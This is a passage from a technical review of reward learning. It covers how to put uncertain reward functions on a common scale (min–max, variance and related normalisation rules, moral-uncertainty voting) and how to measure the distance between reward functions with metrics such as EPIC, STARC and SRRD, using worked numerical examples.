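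Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to avoid these problems by using response times only to rank comparisons within groups of similar ones, such as those that one annotator made on texts of similar length. A faster answer counts as a stronger preference than a slower one in the same group, but the method ignores how much faster it was. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, the method matched Bradley–Terry training while using 61–83% as much data.

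Kaufmann and colleagues found that recorded response times were not a useful signal of preference strength in real language data. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses. The interface also asked workers to explain and grade their preferences, which may have obscured how long they took to decide. The workers' own grades, "slight" or "clear", improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points. The best signal was agreement among the four workers who judged each pair, which improved accuracy by 3.0 points. Agreement is a form of choice frequency, so in this comparison the noise in people's choices was more useful than their stated strength or their speed. However, the benchmark tests only whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, not which signal best measures how much people care.

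## The view that a common scale is a convention

Noise in a person's choices gives a common scale only if the person is equally reliable under every candidate reward function, and prices give one only if a dollar is worth the same under every candidate. Feedback can't confirm either assumption. On the view that the scale is a convention, developers should stop looking for a fact that determines it, choose a rule that treats the candidates fairly, and state which rule they chose.

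Any sum of rewards uses some scale, and a careless choice of scale can let one hypothesis determine almost every choice. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare average utilitarianism, which judges a population by its average wellbeing, with total utilitarianism, which adds everyone's wellbeing together. If the scale is set so that the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant, the stakes in a world of billions are vastly larger under total utilitarianism. It then determines almost every choice, even for a person who thinks it is probably false. If the theories agree instead about worlds with $10^{100}$ inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines almost every choice.

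A theory with tiny credence can dominate in the same way. Suppose a person has 0.0001% credence that lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If a saved life has the same value on this view as on its rivals, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing $10^{94}$ lives, and the person should not lie even to save billions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want to rule out such "fanatical" results with a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions.

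The three philosophers suggest that a rule giving theories equal say could describe how theories really compare, override the real comparison so that no extreme theory dominates, or supply a scale where no real comparison exists. Only the last two uses make the scale a convention. The obvious objection is that nobody can be unfair to a theory, so a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. The philosophers disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare, but they think it clearly matters for the other two uses.

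### Four rules

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the theorem that some planner can reconcile any behaviour with any reward function, worked on this problem with the same three philosophers. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), he considers the set of all policies an agent could follow and writes down the expected return of each policy under each candidate. A normalisation rule measures the size $N(R_i)$ of each list of returns and divides by it, so the agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest

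$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{R_i(\pi)}{N(R_i)}$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in candidate $i$. Candidates that give every policy the same return have no size and drop out.

| Rule | Size $N(R)$ | What the rule makes equal across candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max | $\max R-\min R$ | The gap between the best and worst policies |
| Mean–max | $\max R-\operatorname{mean} R$ | The gain from following the best policy instead of a random one |
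| Variance | $\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\big[(R-\operatorname{mean}R)^2\big]}$ | The standard deviation of the returns |
| Mean difference | $\operatorname{mean}\lvert R(\pi)-R(\pi')\rvert$ | The average gap between two random policies |

Min–max is the oldest of these, and Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories in 2000. Armstrong finds it conceptually odd because it is not clear why the worst possible policy should matter to an agent that will never follow it. He also worries that the rule invites extortion. He finds mean–max more appealing, because the purpose of an agent with a single reward function is to move the outcome from random to best. The mean difference measures spread without squaring, and he thinks this may make it more natural than variance.

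Another choice is to make each person's values sum to 1, as researchers who study voting and the division of goods usually do. If the worst option is worth 0, the gap between the average option and the worst is then the same for everyone. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, notes that this is standard practice and asks why anyone should use normalised values when people's real values are not normalised.

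### One decision, several answers

Suppose an agent can follow one of four policies and is unsure between two reward functions.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $R_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent has credence 0.48 in $R_1$ and 0.52 in $R_2$. Min–max normalisation leaves the rewards unchanged, so A scores 0.48, B scores 0.52, and the agent picks B. Variance normalisation divides $R_1$ by 0.433 and $R_2$ by 0.5, so A scores 1.11, B scores 1.04, and the agent picks A.

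C is identical to B under both reward functions, so the agent loses nothing if C is deleted. But without C, both standard deviations are 0.471, and variance normalisation switches to favouring B, by 1.10 to 1.02.

Raising the credence in $R_1$ to 0.55 makes min–max and mean–max pick different policies. With all four policies available, min–max picks A, by 0.55 to 0.45. Mean–max divides $R_1$ by 0.75 and $R_2$ by 0.5, so it picks B, by 0.90 to 0.73. The next table gives the credence in $R_1$ above which each rule picks A.

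| Rule | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 50% | 50% |
| Mean–max | 60% | 50% |
| Variance | 46% | 50% |
| Mean difference | 43% | 50% |

The rules give different results because half the policies are good under $R_2$ and only one in four is good under $R_1$. A random policy already does fairly well under $R_2$, so the best policy adds little, and mean–max therefore enlarges $R_2$. An even split between good and bad policies also has the widest spread, so the rules based on spread shrink $R_2$. Without C, the two reward functions are mirror images. Armstrong points out elsewhere that in such symmetric cases, every rule that normalises candidates one at a time gives the same result.

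### Why equal variance might be fair

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue against min–max with the example of Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% credence to a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Under min–max, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she should not lie. This would hold even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

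Equal variance does better here because the utilitarian extremes are rare, so the standard deviation is much smaller than the range. But the improvement may not be enough. Suppose half of all options involve lying, and one option in a billion affects ten billion lives while the rest affect only a few. Squaring gives the rare options so much weight that the utilitarian standard deviation is about 300,000 lives. Saving a family of four then counts for far less than a 1% chance that lying is absolutely wrong. Equal variance permits Sophie to lie only if options with enormous stakes are much rarer than one in a billion.

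Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put more weight on two proofs. A reward function that gives every option the same value has no effect on the decision, so they measure a candidate's say by its distance from the nearest flat function of this kind. In the four-policy example, the flat function nearest to $R_1$ gives every policy 0.25, and the straight-line distance is

$$\sqrt{0.75^2+3\times0.25^2}\approx0.87$$

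The distance for $R_2$ is 1. Straight-line distance is always the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options, so these distances have the same ratio as the standard deviations, 0.433 and 0.5, and equal distance means equal variance.

But other ways of measuring distance give other rules. Using only the largest gap on any single option gives min–max, and adding up the gaps on all options gives a rule based on average distance from the median. Straight-line distance is the only one in this family that treats all directions alike. The paper concedes that the choice of distance may be a matter of mathematical taste.

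The other proof uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. It assumes we don't know how credence is divided among theories, then adds a tiny amount of credence to one of them. The chance that this flips the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between them under that theory, since a larger gap reverses more near-ties. Making this chance equal for all theories gives the mean-difference rule. A flip also matters more under the theory when the gap is larger, so the expected benefit is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap between two random options is twice the variance, so making the expected benefit equal gives variance normalisation.

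Both proofs treat the options symmetrically, so adding copies of an option can change the result. The paper tentatively argues for variance because it follows from the most natural version of each argument. That is a reasonable ground for choosing a convention, but it is not evidence of how much a person cares about anything.

### Which options to normalise over

A narrow rule rescales the candidates afresh in each decision, using only the options then available. A broad rule rescales them once, over all the options the agent might ever face. Narrow rules are easier to apply, but they can lead to cycles. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give this example:

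| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With only two options, every narrow rule picks the option with more credence. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation and several related approaches can also prescribe a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory the agent considers, than the opposite choices. This can easily happen with a narrow rule. For example, an agent with equal credence in three theories might be offered three deals in turn, each of which gains 1 point under two of the theories and loses 10 under the third, with a different theory losing each time. The agent accepts each deal because theories with two thirds of its credence favour it, and ends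 up 8 points worse off under all three theories. A broad rule gives the theories fixed and equal weights here, so the agent refuses every deal.

Narrow rules also make every decision equally important under every candidate. Rescaling a chatbot's rewards separately for each prompt, as some training software does for other reasons, would give a spelling correction on one prompt the same weight as a dangerous medical error on another.

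Broad rules avoid these problems but require a probability for every option the agent might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the agent's prior probabilities, from before it has learned anything, so that the scale does not shift as it learns. They accept that people will often be unable to apply such a rule, since their aim is to describe which choice is correct, not to provide the procedure a developer would need to find it.

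### Copies, irrelevant facts and reversed signs

| Property | Min–max | Mean–max | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of an option make no difference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Irrelevant facts make no difference | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| $R$ and $-R$ have the same size | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an option that nobody would choose makes no difference | No | No | No | No |
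| Misreporting never pays | No | No | No | No |

Policy C showed that adding a copy of an option can change the variance. Dividing B's original probability between B and C keeps the variance the same as it was without C, but someone first has to notice that the two options are equivalent.

Armstrong worries more about irrelevant facts. Suppose an assistant will receive either a medical question or a request for a poem, with equal probability. Only the medical answer matters under $R_1$, and only the poem matters under $R_2$. In both cases, half the possible responses are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, so the returns of random policies have a standard deviation of 0.25 under each reward function. Now suppose that, before writing a poem, the assistant also learns whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected. It can then write a different poem for each colour.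 A random policy will often combine a good poem with a bad one, so its return tends to be closer to the average. The standard deviation under $R_2$ falls to 0.18, and variance normalisation gives $R_2$ 41% more weight, although the star is irrelevant under both reward functions. The best, worst and average returns stay the same, so min–max and mean–max normalisation are unaffected.

Mean–max can give a reward function and its reverse very different weights. If 99 options are worth 1 and one is worth 0, the best option beats the average by 0.01. If one option is worth 1 and 99 are worth 0, the best option beats the average by 0.99. Mean–max equalizes these gaps, so it gives the first reward function 99 times as much weight as the second. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the rule for this reason.

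Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an option nobody would choose not change the choice among the others. Ecoffet and Lehman use a version of the trolley problem to show how it fails. A runaway trolley will hit ten people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. Utilitarianism assigns −10 to doing nothing and −1 to switching. A deontological theory, which here counts only the harm the agent causes, assigns 0 and −1. With 60% credence in utilitarianism, all four rules favour switching. The agent then gains a "doomsday" option, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory. It is the worst option under both, but it widens the range of utilitarian values so much that all four rules now favour doing nothing.

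Economists call min–max "relative utilitarianism" when they use it to add up different people's utilities. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection to Kenneth Arrow in 1951, and responds by rescaling only over options that are not worse for everyone than some alternative. That would remove doomsday, though Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in more complicated cases. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, Armstrong points to a deeper obstacle, which is that independence conflicts with treating options alike whatever their labels. In the cyclic example, if R, S and T have equal credence, symmetry forces a tie between A, B and C, but without C, two of the three theories favour B over A.

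People who supply their own reward functions can gain by misreporting them. Suppose two people have weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The first values three options at 1, 0.6 and 0, and the second values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Under min–max normalisation, the middle option wins with 0.55. If the first person claims to value it at 0.4, its score drops to 0.45 and that person's favourite wins with 0.51. Armstrong reports a result by Cotton-Barratt that variance normalisation resists such distortion in some circumstances when the person doesn't know what the others want.

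He concludes that min–max, which he calls the "dumbest" rule, has the best formal properties. A commenter on his post objects that nobody can search every possible policy for the best and worst, and that an adversary could exploit such a search, whereas a developer can estimate a variance from a sample.

### Equalising the value of a dollar

In the same comments, Paul Christiano proposed giving one dollar the same value under every theory. The agent's behaviour would then no longer depend on what would happen if it followed the worst conceivable policy. A developer who uses willingness to pay to compare hypotheses about one person must make the same assumption, but Christiano offered it as a rule, not as a fact about the person.

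The rule divides each reward function by the value it gives to an extra dollar, so one that gives the dollar no value gets unlimited weight. Christiano suggested replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the agent owns, since most reward functions give value to at least some of it. He also thought that maximizing a reward function that gives no value to resources would be unlikely to require any. Armstrong objected that the value of an extra dollar reflects only small changes from the present situation, so two almost identical reward functions could get very different weights. Christiano replied that most real decisions are about small changes too.

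Christiano then found an error in his reasoning. Suppose the value of spending under some theory grows with the logarithm of the amount. If spending falls from \$50 to \$25, the value of an extra dollar doubles, so the theory's weight halves. The agent therefore spends even less on it, and its spending shrinks toward zero. Christiano still considered the approach sane for learning a person's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

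Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, give a general account of what a shared unit is. They look for a change to the world, $\varphi_t$, that adds $t$ units of something and raises every person's utility by the same amount:

$$u(\varphi_t(x))=u(x)+t$$

Giving everyone $t$ more dollars can be such a change, if each dollar adds the same value however many a person already has. For preferences over gambles, they prove that min–max is one of several well-known methods of adding utilities, and that these methods differ only in the unit they use. Choosing between units, when more than one is available, takes further economic or ethical judgement. Their work is about comparing utilities between people, but it supports the view that the choice is a convention. It also shows that converting to money is not always safe, since in one of their examples, adding up households'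 welfare in money at common reference prices reverses the ranking of two tax reforms that raise equal revenue.

Armstrong later described most of the rules in terms of how much of its own utility an agent would give up to replace one way of choosing policies with another (*Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, 2019). Min–max corresponds to taking control from a nemesis who would choose the worst policy, mean–max to taking control from a process that chooses at random, and the mean difference to swapping the worse of two random outcomes for the better. Variance doesn't fit this scheme because it depends on squared utility.

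*Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) raises two problems with the random policy in mean–max. "Random" is ambiguous, since an agent that types random characters will produce a short command more often than a long one. The policy also includes actions that no candidate's best policy would take. The paper suggests a different baseline, which picks a candidate at random according to credence and follows its best policy. Copies of an option then make no difference, but credence counts twice. Suppose two candidates have credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and the best outcome under each is worth 1 under that candidate and 0 under the other. The baseline falls short of the best outcome by 0.1 under the likelier candidate and by 0.9 under the other. Dividing by these shortfalls turns credence odds of 9 to 1 into weights of 81 to 1.

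### Agents trained to vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tested two ways of giving theories equal say in reinforcement learning, using small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory and spends votes from a fixed budget for or against each action. The votes count in proportion to credence. In variance voting, the programmers calculate the votes directly, and in each state $s$ the agent takes the action $a$ with the highest total

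$$\sum_i \frac{C_i}{\sigma_i}\,Q_i(s,a)$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected future return of action $a$ in state $s$ under theory $i$. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ measures how much these returns differ between the available actions, averaged over the states the agent encounters. This averaging makes the rule broad, so some decisions can matter more than others. Ecoffet and Lehman also prove that, under certain assumptions, a form of variance voting follows from Nash voting if each voter can choose only the scale and zero point of its theory's values.

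In the basic trolley problem, the stakes did not affect the result of Nash voting. Both voters spent their whole budgets, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. When the voters faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, they saved some of their budgets, which made Nash voting partly sensitive to the stakes. Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes throughout.

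Another problem included a compromise.

| | Push a man onto the track | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological value | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never diverted the trolley, because whichever voter had more credence could impose its favourite option. Variance voting diverted it when the credences were similar. Adding the doomsday option changed variance voting's decisions in many situations. It did not affect Nash voting, but Nash voting was difficult to train to a stable result. The experiments illustrate these trade-offs, though grid-world results cannot show which method gives the fairer weights.

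### What has followed

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) treats moral theories as parties to a negotiation. The bargaining model has many of the properties they had hoped for, but so does a credence-weighted sum with a normalisation rule, and they leave open which is better.

Some recent systems avoid choosing a multiplier. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) replaces each person's rewards with a ranking of all possible policies and scores a policy by the share of policies it beats, so doubling someone's rewards changes nothing. But the share still depends on how one counts policies. In the four-policy example, with credence 0.48 in $R_1$, A beats three quarters of the policies under $R_1$ and B beats half under $R_2$, so A wins by 0.36 to 0.26. Deleting C again makes B win. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*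 (2025) instead lets the user rank moral theories by priority, so that any gain under a higher-ranked theory outweighs every gain under a lower one. This needs no common scale because it rules out trade-offs between those theories.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let the credence in a theory vary between actions. They imagine a firefighting robot that can save either a patient or a stock of insulin. It can predict the benefit of saving the patient but not the long-run benefit of saving the insulin, so its credence in utilitarianism is lower when it evaluates the insulin. They prove that the robot may then choose an action that is worse under every theory. Suppose the insulin is worth 10 and the patient 9 under utilitarianism, and 2 and 1 under a rival theory. If the credence in utilitarianism is 10% for the insulin and 50% for the patient, the insulin scores 2.8 and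 the patient 5. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and not necessarily as a mistake. But the reversal depends on where each theory's zero is placed. If we subtract 9 from both utilitarian values and 1 from both rival values, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0. With credences that vary by action, a developer therefore has to choose by convention both the multiplier for each theory's values and the constant added to them.

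Normalisation rules also affect practical proposals. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) learns how much weight each stakeholder puts on different criteria for allocating donor hearts. It scales each stakeholder's vector of weights to Euclidean length 1, then averages the vectors. It notes that the method requires a common normalisation, but that making the weights sum to 1 would also work. The two conventions can give different policies. If one stakeholder cares only about the first of two criteria and another cares about both equally, the first criterion counts 2.4 times as much as the second under the first convention and 3 times as much under the second.

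## Measuring the distance between reward functions with scale removed

Normalisation rules rescale candidate reward functions so that a developer can add them together. Researchers who test reward-learning methods instead rescale to measure how far a learned reward function is from the true one. They want this distance to depend only on the behaviour that each function favours.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is misleading to measure distance by subtracting one reward function from the other and taking the length of the result. If $R_2$ gives a blunt answer 0 and a tactful one 1, its distance from $1000R_2$ is 999, although both rank the answers the same way. The distance between $0.001R_2$ and $-0.001R_2$ is only 0.002, although they rank the answers in opposite orders. Potential shaping causes the same problem, because it can change the reward of a step by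 any amount without changing the best policy.

Researchers have more often evaluated a learned reward function by training a policy on it and observing how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can make a good reward function look bad if training fails, and can also hide the faults of a bad one. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so it passes the test. If A is out of reach after deployment, the same agent goes to C, the state the person likes least.

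### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that needs no policy training, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It begins by converting each reward function to a canonical form, which is the same for all functions that differ only by potential shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random draws from all states and actions. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving state $s$, it lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for $s'$ likewise cancels the change that shaping makes at $s'$, and the last term centres the result on zero.

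The next step is to compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms over some distribution of transitions, known as the coverage distribution, and convert it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is based on correlation, so it ignores positive multipliers and added constants. It is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exact opposites. Uncorrelated functions have a distance of 0.71, so a distance of 0.7 does not indicate partial agreement.

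Suppose an agent can stay in room X or Y or move between them, with $\gamma=0.5$. The function $R$ gives 4 points for moving from X to Y and 0 for anything else. Doubling $R$ and then shaping it with a potential of −8 in room Y gives $R'$.

| Step | $R$ | $R'$ | $C(R)$ | $C(R')$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| X to Y | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Y to X | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stay in Y | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | −1 |

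Under $R$, the average reward is 2 for leaving X (counting a stay as a step), 0 for leaving Y, and 1 overall. The canonical reward for going from X to Y is therefore $4+0.5\times0-2-0.5\times1=1.5$. The raw columns have a correlation of exactly 0, and $R'$ seems to favour leaving Y. But the canonical columns differ only by a factor of 2, so their correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. Under both functions, the agent does best by moving back and forth between X and Y.

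EPIC can also distinguish reward functions that would produce the same behaviour in training. Gleave and colleagues give two reward functions for a small grid, one of which puts a cliff beside the shortest path. The best route is the same under both when every move succeeds, but on slippery ground the cliff makes a detour worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27.

### What EPIC promised and delivered

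Regret is the return that an agent loses by following one reward function when another is correct. Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits it. If $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ are the best policies under $R_1$ and $R_2$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1^*)-J_1(\pi_2^*)\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

where $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the rewards and $K$ is at least 1 and grows when the coverage distribution neglects transitions that the two policies make. The bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than $2/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so even with $K=1$ the bound adds nothing until the distance is below 1/8.

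In a simple task with an agent on a line, EPIC gave distances below 0.001 between equivalent rewards. Two alternative measures that Gleave and colleagues devised gave distances of 0.56 and 0.58 for one equivalent pair. The slower of the two took 31 hours to run the full set of comparisons, while EPIC took less than two.

They then learned reward functions for steering a point around a wall, using artificial feedback generated from the true reward. The table gives each function's EPIC distance from the true reward under coverage distributions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of both. The last two columns give the true return of policies trained on each function, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

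| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
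| "Mirage" | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Small distances went with good returns, even in the altered maze, but the four learned functions fall into a near pair and a far pair, so they are weak evidence for a general relationship. Gleave and colleagues designed the last function, Mirage, to have a misleadingly small distance. It matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The random policy and the expert rarely go there, so under both of their coverage distributions Mirage has a smaller distance from the true reward than any learned function, yet a policy trained on it fails completely.

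### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues asked for a stronger guarantee, which covers any change of policy rather than only the best ones. Suppose $R_1$ is correct, and a developer replaces policy $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$ because $R_2$ rates it at least as highly, so that $J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)$. A distance $d$ is *sound* if there is one constant $U$ such that, for every pair of reward functions and every such replacement,

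$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

The bracket is the attainable range, the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can get under $R_1$. A small distance then guarantees that the developer loses only a small share of what was at stake. A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that, for every pair of reward functions, some replacement of this kind costs at least

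$$L\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

so two functions cannot be far apart if following either one is harmless under the other. (The full definition also puts two functions that are indifferent between all policies at distance zero.)

EPIC is neither sound nor complete. In one counterexample, an agent chooses action $a$ or $b$, and either action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Both states lead back to the start without reward.

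| Function | $a$, lands in A | $a$, lands in B | $b$, lands in A | $b$, lands in B | Average for $a$ | Average for $b$ | EPIC distance from F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 101 | −99 | 100 | −100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 100 | −100 | 101 | −99 | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

(The distances assume $\gamma=0.9$ and equal weight on every conceivable transition.) Opposite actions are optimal under F and G, and following G when F is correct loses everything the agent could have gained. But the large rewards of ±100, which cancel on average whatever the agent does, dominate the correlation, so the distance between F and G is almost zero. With rewards of ±10,000, the distance falls to 0.00005 and the loss is still total, so no constant $U$ is large enough. The bound that Gleave and colleagues proved still holds because it multiplies the distance by $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$,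 which grows as fast as the distance shrinks. F and H agree about every policy here, but their EPIC distance is that of unrelated reward functions.

In EPIC's defence, its designers meant it for developers who do not know which environment the agent will end up in. If $a$ led to A 60% of the time and $b$ still led there half the time, F and G would both strongly favour $a$, so they are close in many environments. If the odds for the two actions were swapped, F would favour $b$ while H still favoured $a$. Gleave and colleagues also observe that no distance can be complete in every environment at once, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference and regret is always zero. But this defence is limited, because Skalse and colleagues prove that some reward functions rank policies identically in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance.

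### STARC

Skalse and colleagues tie the comparison to a particular environment. Their family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), has a canonicalisation step that removes potential shaping and also any movement of reward between the possible results of an action. One way to do it uses a fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and its expected future return $V^\pi(s)$ from each state:

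$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

This time $S'$ follows the environment's own probabilities. The method then divides the result by its size, as measured by some norm $n$, and takes the distance $m$ between the two standardised functions:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\,\frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

A function whose canonical form is zero everywhere stays as it is. In the example, F becomes 0.5 for $a$ and −0.5 for $b$, with zero in the other states. H becomes the same function, and G becomes that function with the signs reversed. With ordinary Euclidean length for both $n$ and $m$, the distance from F to H is 0, and the distance from F to G is 2, the largest possible.

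For a chatbot that earns one reward per response, this canonical form subtracts a separate baseline for each prompt. The baseline, $V^\pi$, is the average score of a reference model's responses to that prompt. If the reference model gives two medical answers equally often and they score 2 and 5, they become −1.5 and 1.5. Adding 10 to both original scores doesn't change these results. Such a shift can't be ruled out from annotators' choices.

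Every STARC distance is both sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions, because canonicalisation discards everything that cannot affect the ranking of policies. It removes the rewards of ±100, which made F large without widening its attainable range, before the method divides by size. Skalse and colleagues show that the attainable range is itself a norm on canonical functions. In a finite environment, any two norms stay within constant factors of each other, so the size that the method divides by now stays within constant factors of the attainable range. The division leaves only a direction, and the further two directions diverge, the more a policy change that one function favours can reduce the return under the other.

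The STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors, and conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. That holds for their definition of regret, but constant factors can still matter a good deal in practice, as their experiments showed.

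They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and tested how well 223 distance measures correlated with the regret of the best policies across 49,152 pairs of reward functions. EPIC reached a correlation of 0.778, and STARC, with Euclidean length in both places, reached 0.856. Replacing Euclidean length with the sum of absolute values raised STARC to 0.873. EPIC's canonical form was much more sensitive to the choice of norms, and one choice cut its correlation to 0.052. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) had proposed another distance in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, to avoid judging learned rewards on impossible transitions. It replaces EPIC's random states with ones that the agent could reach next, and scored 0.782.

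The results were less accurate in a test on a simulated robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate the distances from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward came out at 0.90 instead of 0, and the negated reward at 1.71 instead of 2. A function that also rewarded a second target (1.26) and a random function (1.38) fell between them, so the order was right. Skalse and colleagues attribute the errors to sampling noise, which adds to the measured distance when the method sums absolute differences. The regret bound would be of little use with such an estimate.

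### When most transitions are missing

EPIC averages over every conceivable transition, but real data contain few of them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid. It has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400.

EPIC doesn't remove all of the shaping when transitions are missing. Nyanhongo and colleagues took eight states with a reward of 1 for every step, added random shaping, and computed EPIC's canonical reward for a single step 1,000 times. With all transitions present, the canonical reward was the same every time. Its standard deviation was 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were, both well above the original reward of 1.

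Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over the states that actually follow in the data. That average alone would leave the potentials of those states in the result, so the formula has eight terms, compared with EPIC's four, and the extra terms cancel those potentials. If the data include nearly all the transitions that follow naturally from the observed states, the proven upper bound on the remaining shaping error is a third of EPIC's. On a 20 × 20 grid where the agent could move only to adjacent cells, SRRD was far better at identifying shaped copies of the same reward than EPIC, which did hardly better than comparing the raw rewards.

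Nyanhongo and colleagues also used each distance to guess which agent a reward function came from, based on the most similar functions with known agents. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type. With the game's own score as the reward in StarCraft II, accuracy was 67.4% for EPIC and 76.5% for SRRD. No method reached 64% on hospital records. They left out STARC because estimating $V^\pi$ can take nearly as much computation as the policy training that these distances are supposed to avoid. It therefore remains open whether STARC would do better on sparse data when there is enough compute to run it.

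### Doing without the true reward

All these distances compare the learned reward with a reference. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that contain true rewards, which are mostly benchmarks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) replaces the true reward with a person's ranking of trajectories, or of lotteries over trajectories. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient counts the pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, subtracts the pairs on which they disagree, and divides by the total, with an adjustment for ties. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and neither rescaling nor potential shaping affects it as long as the trajectories start in the same way.

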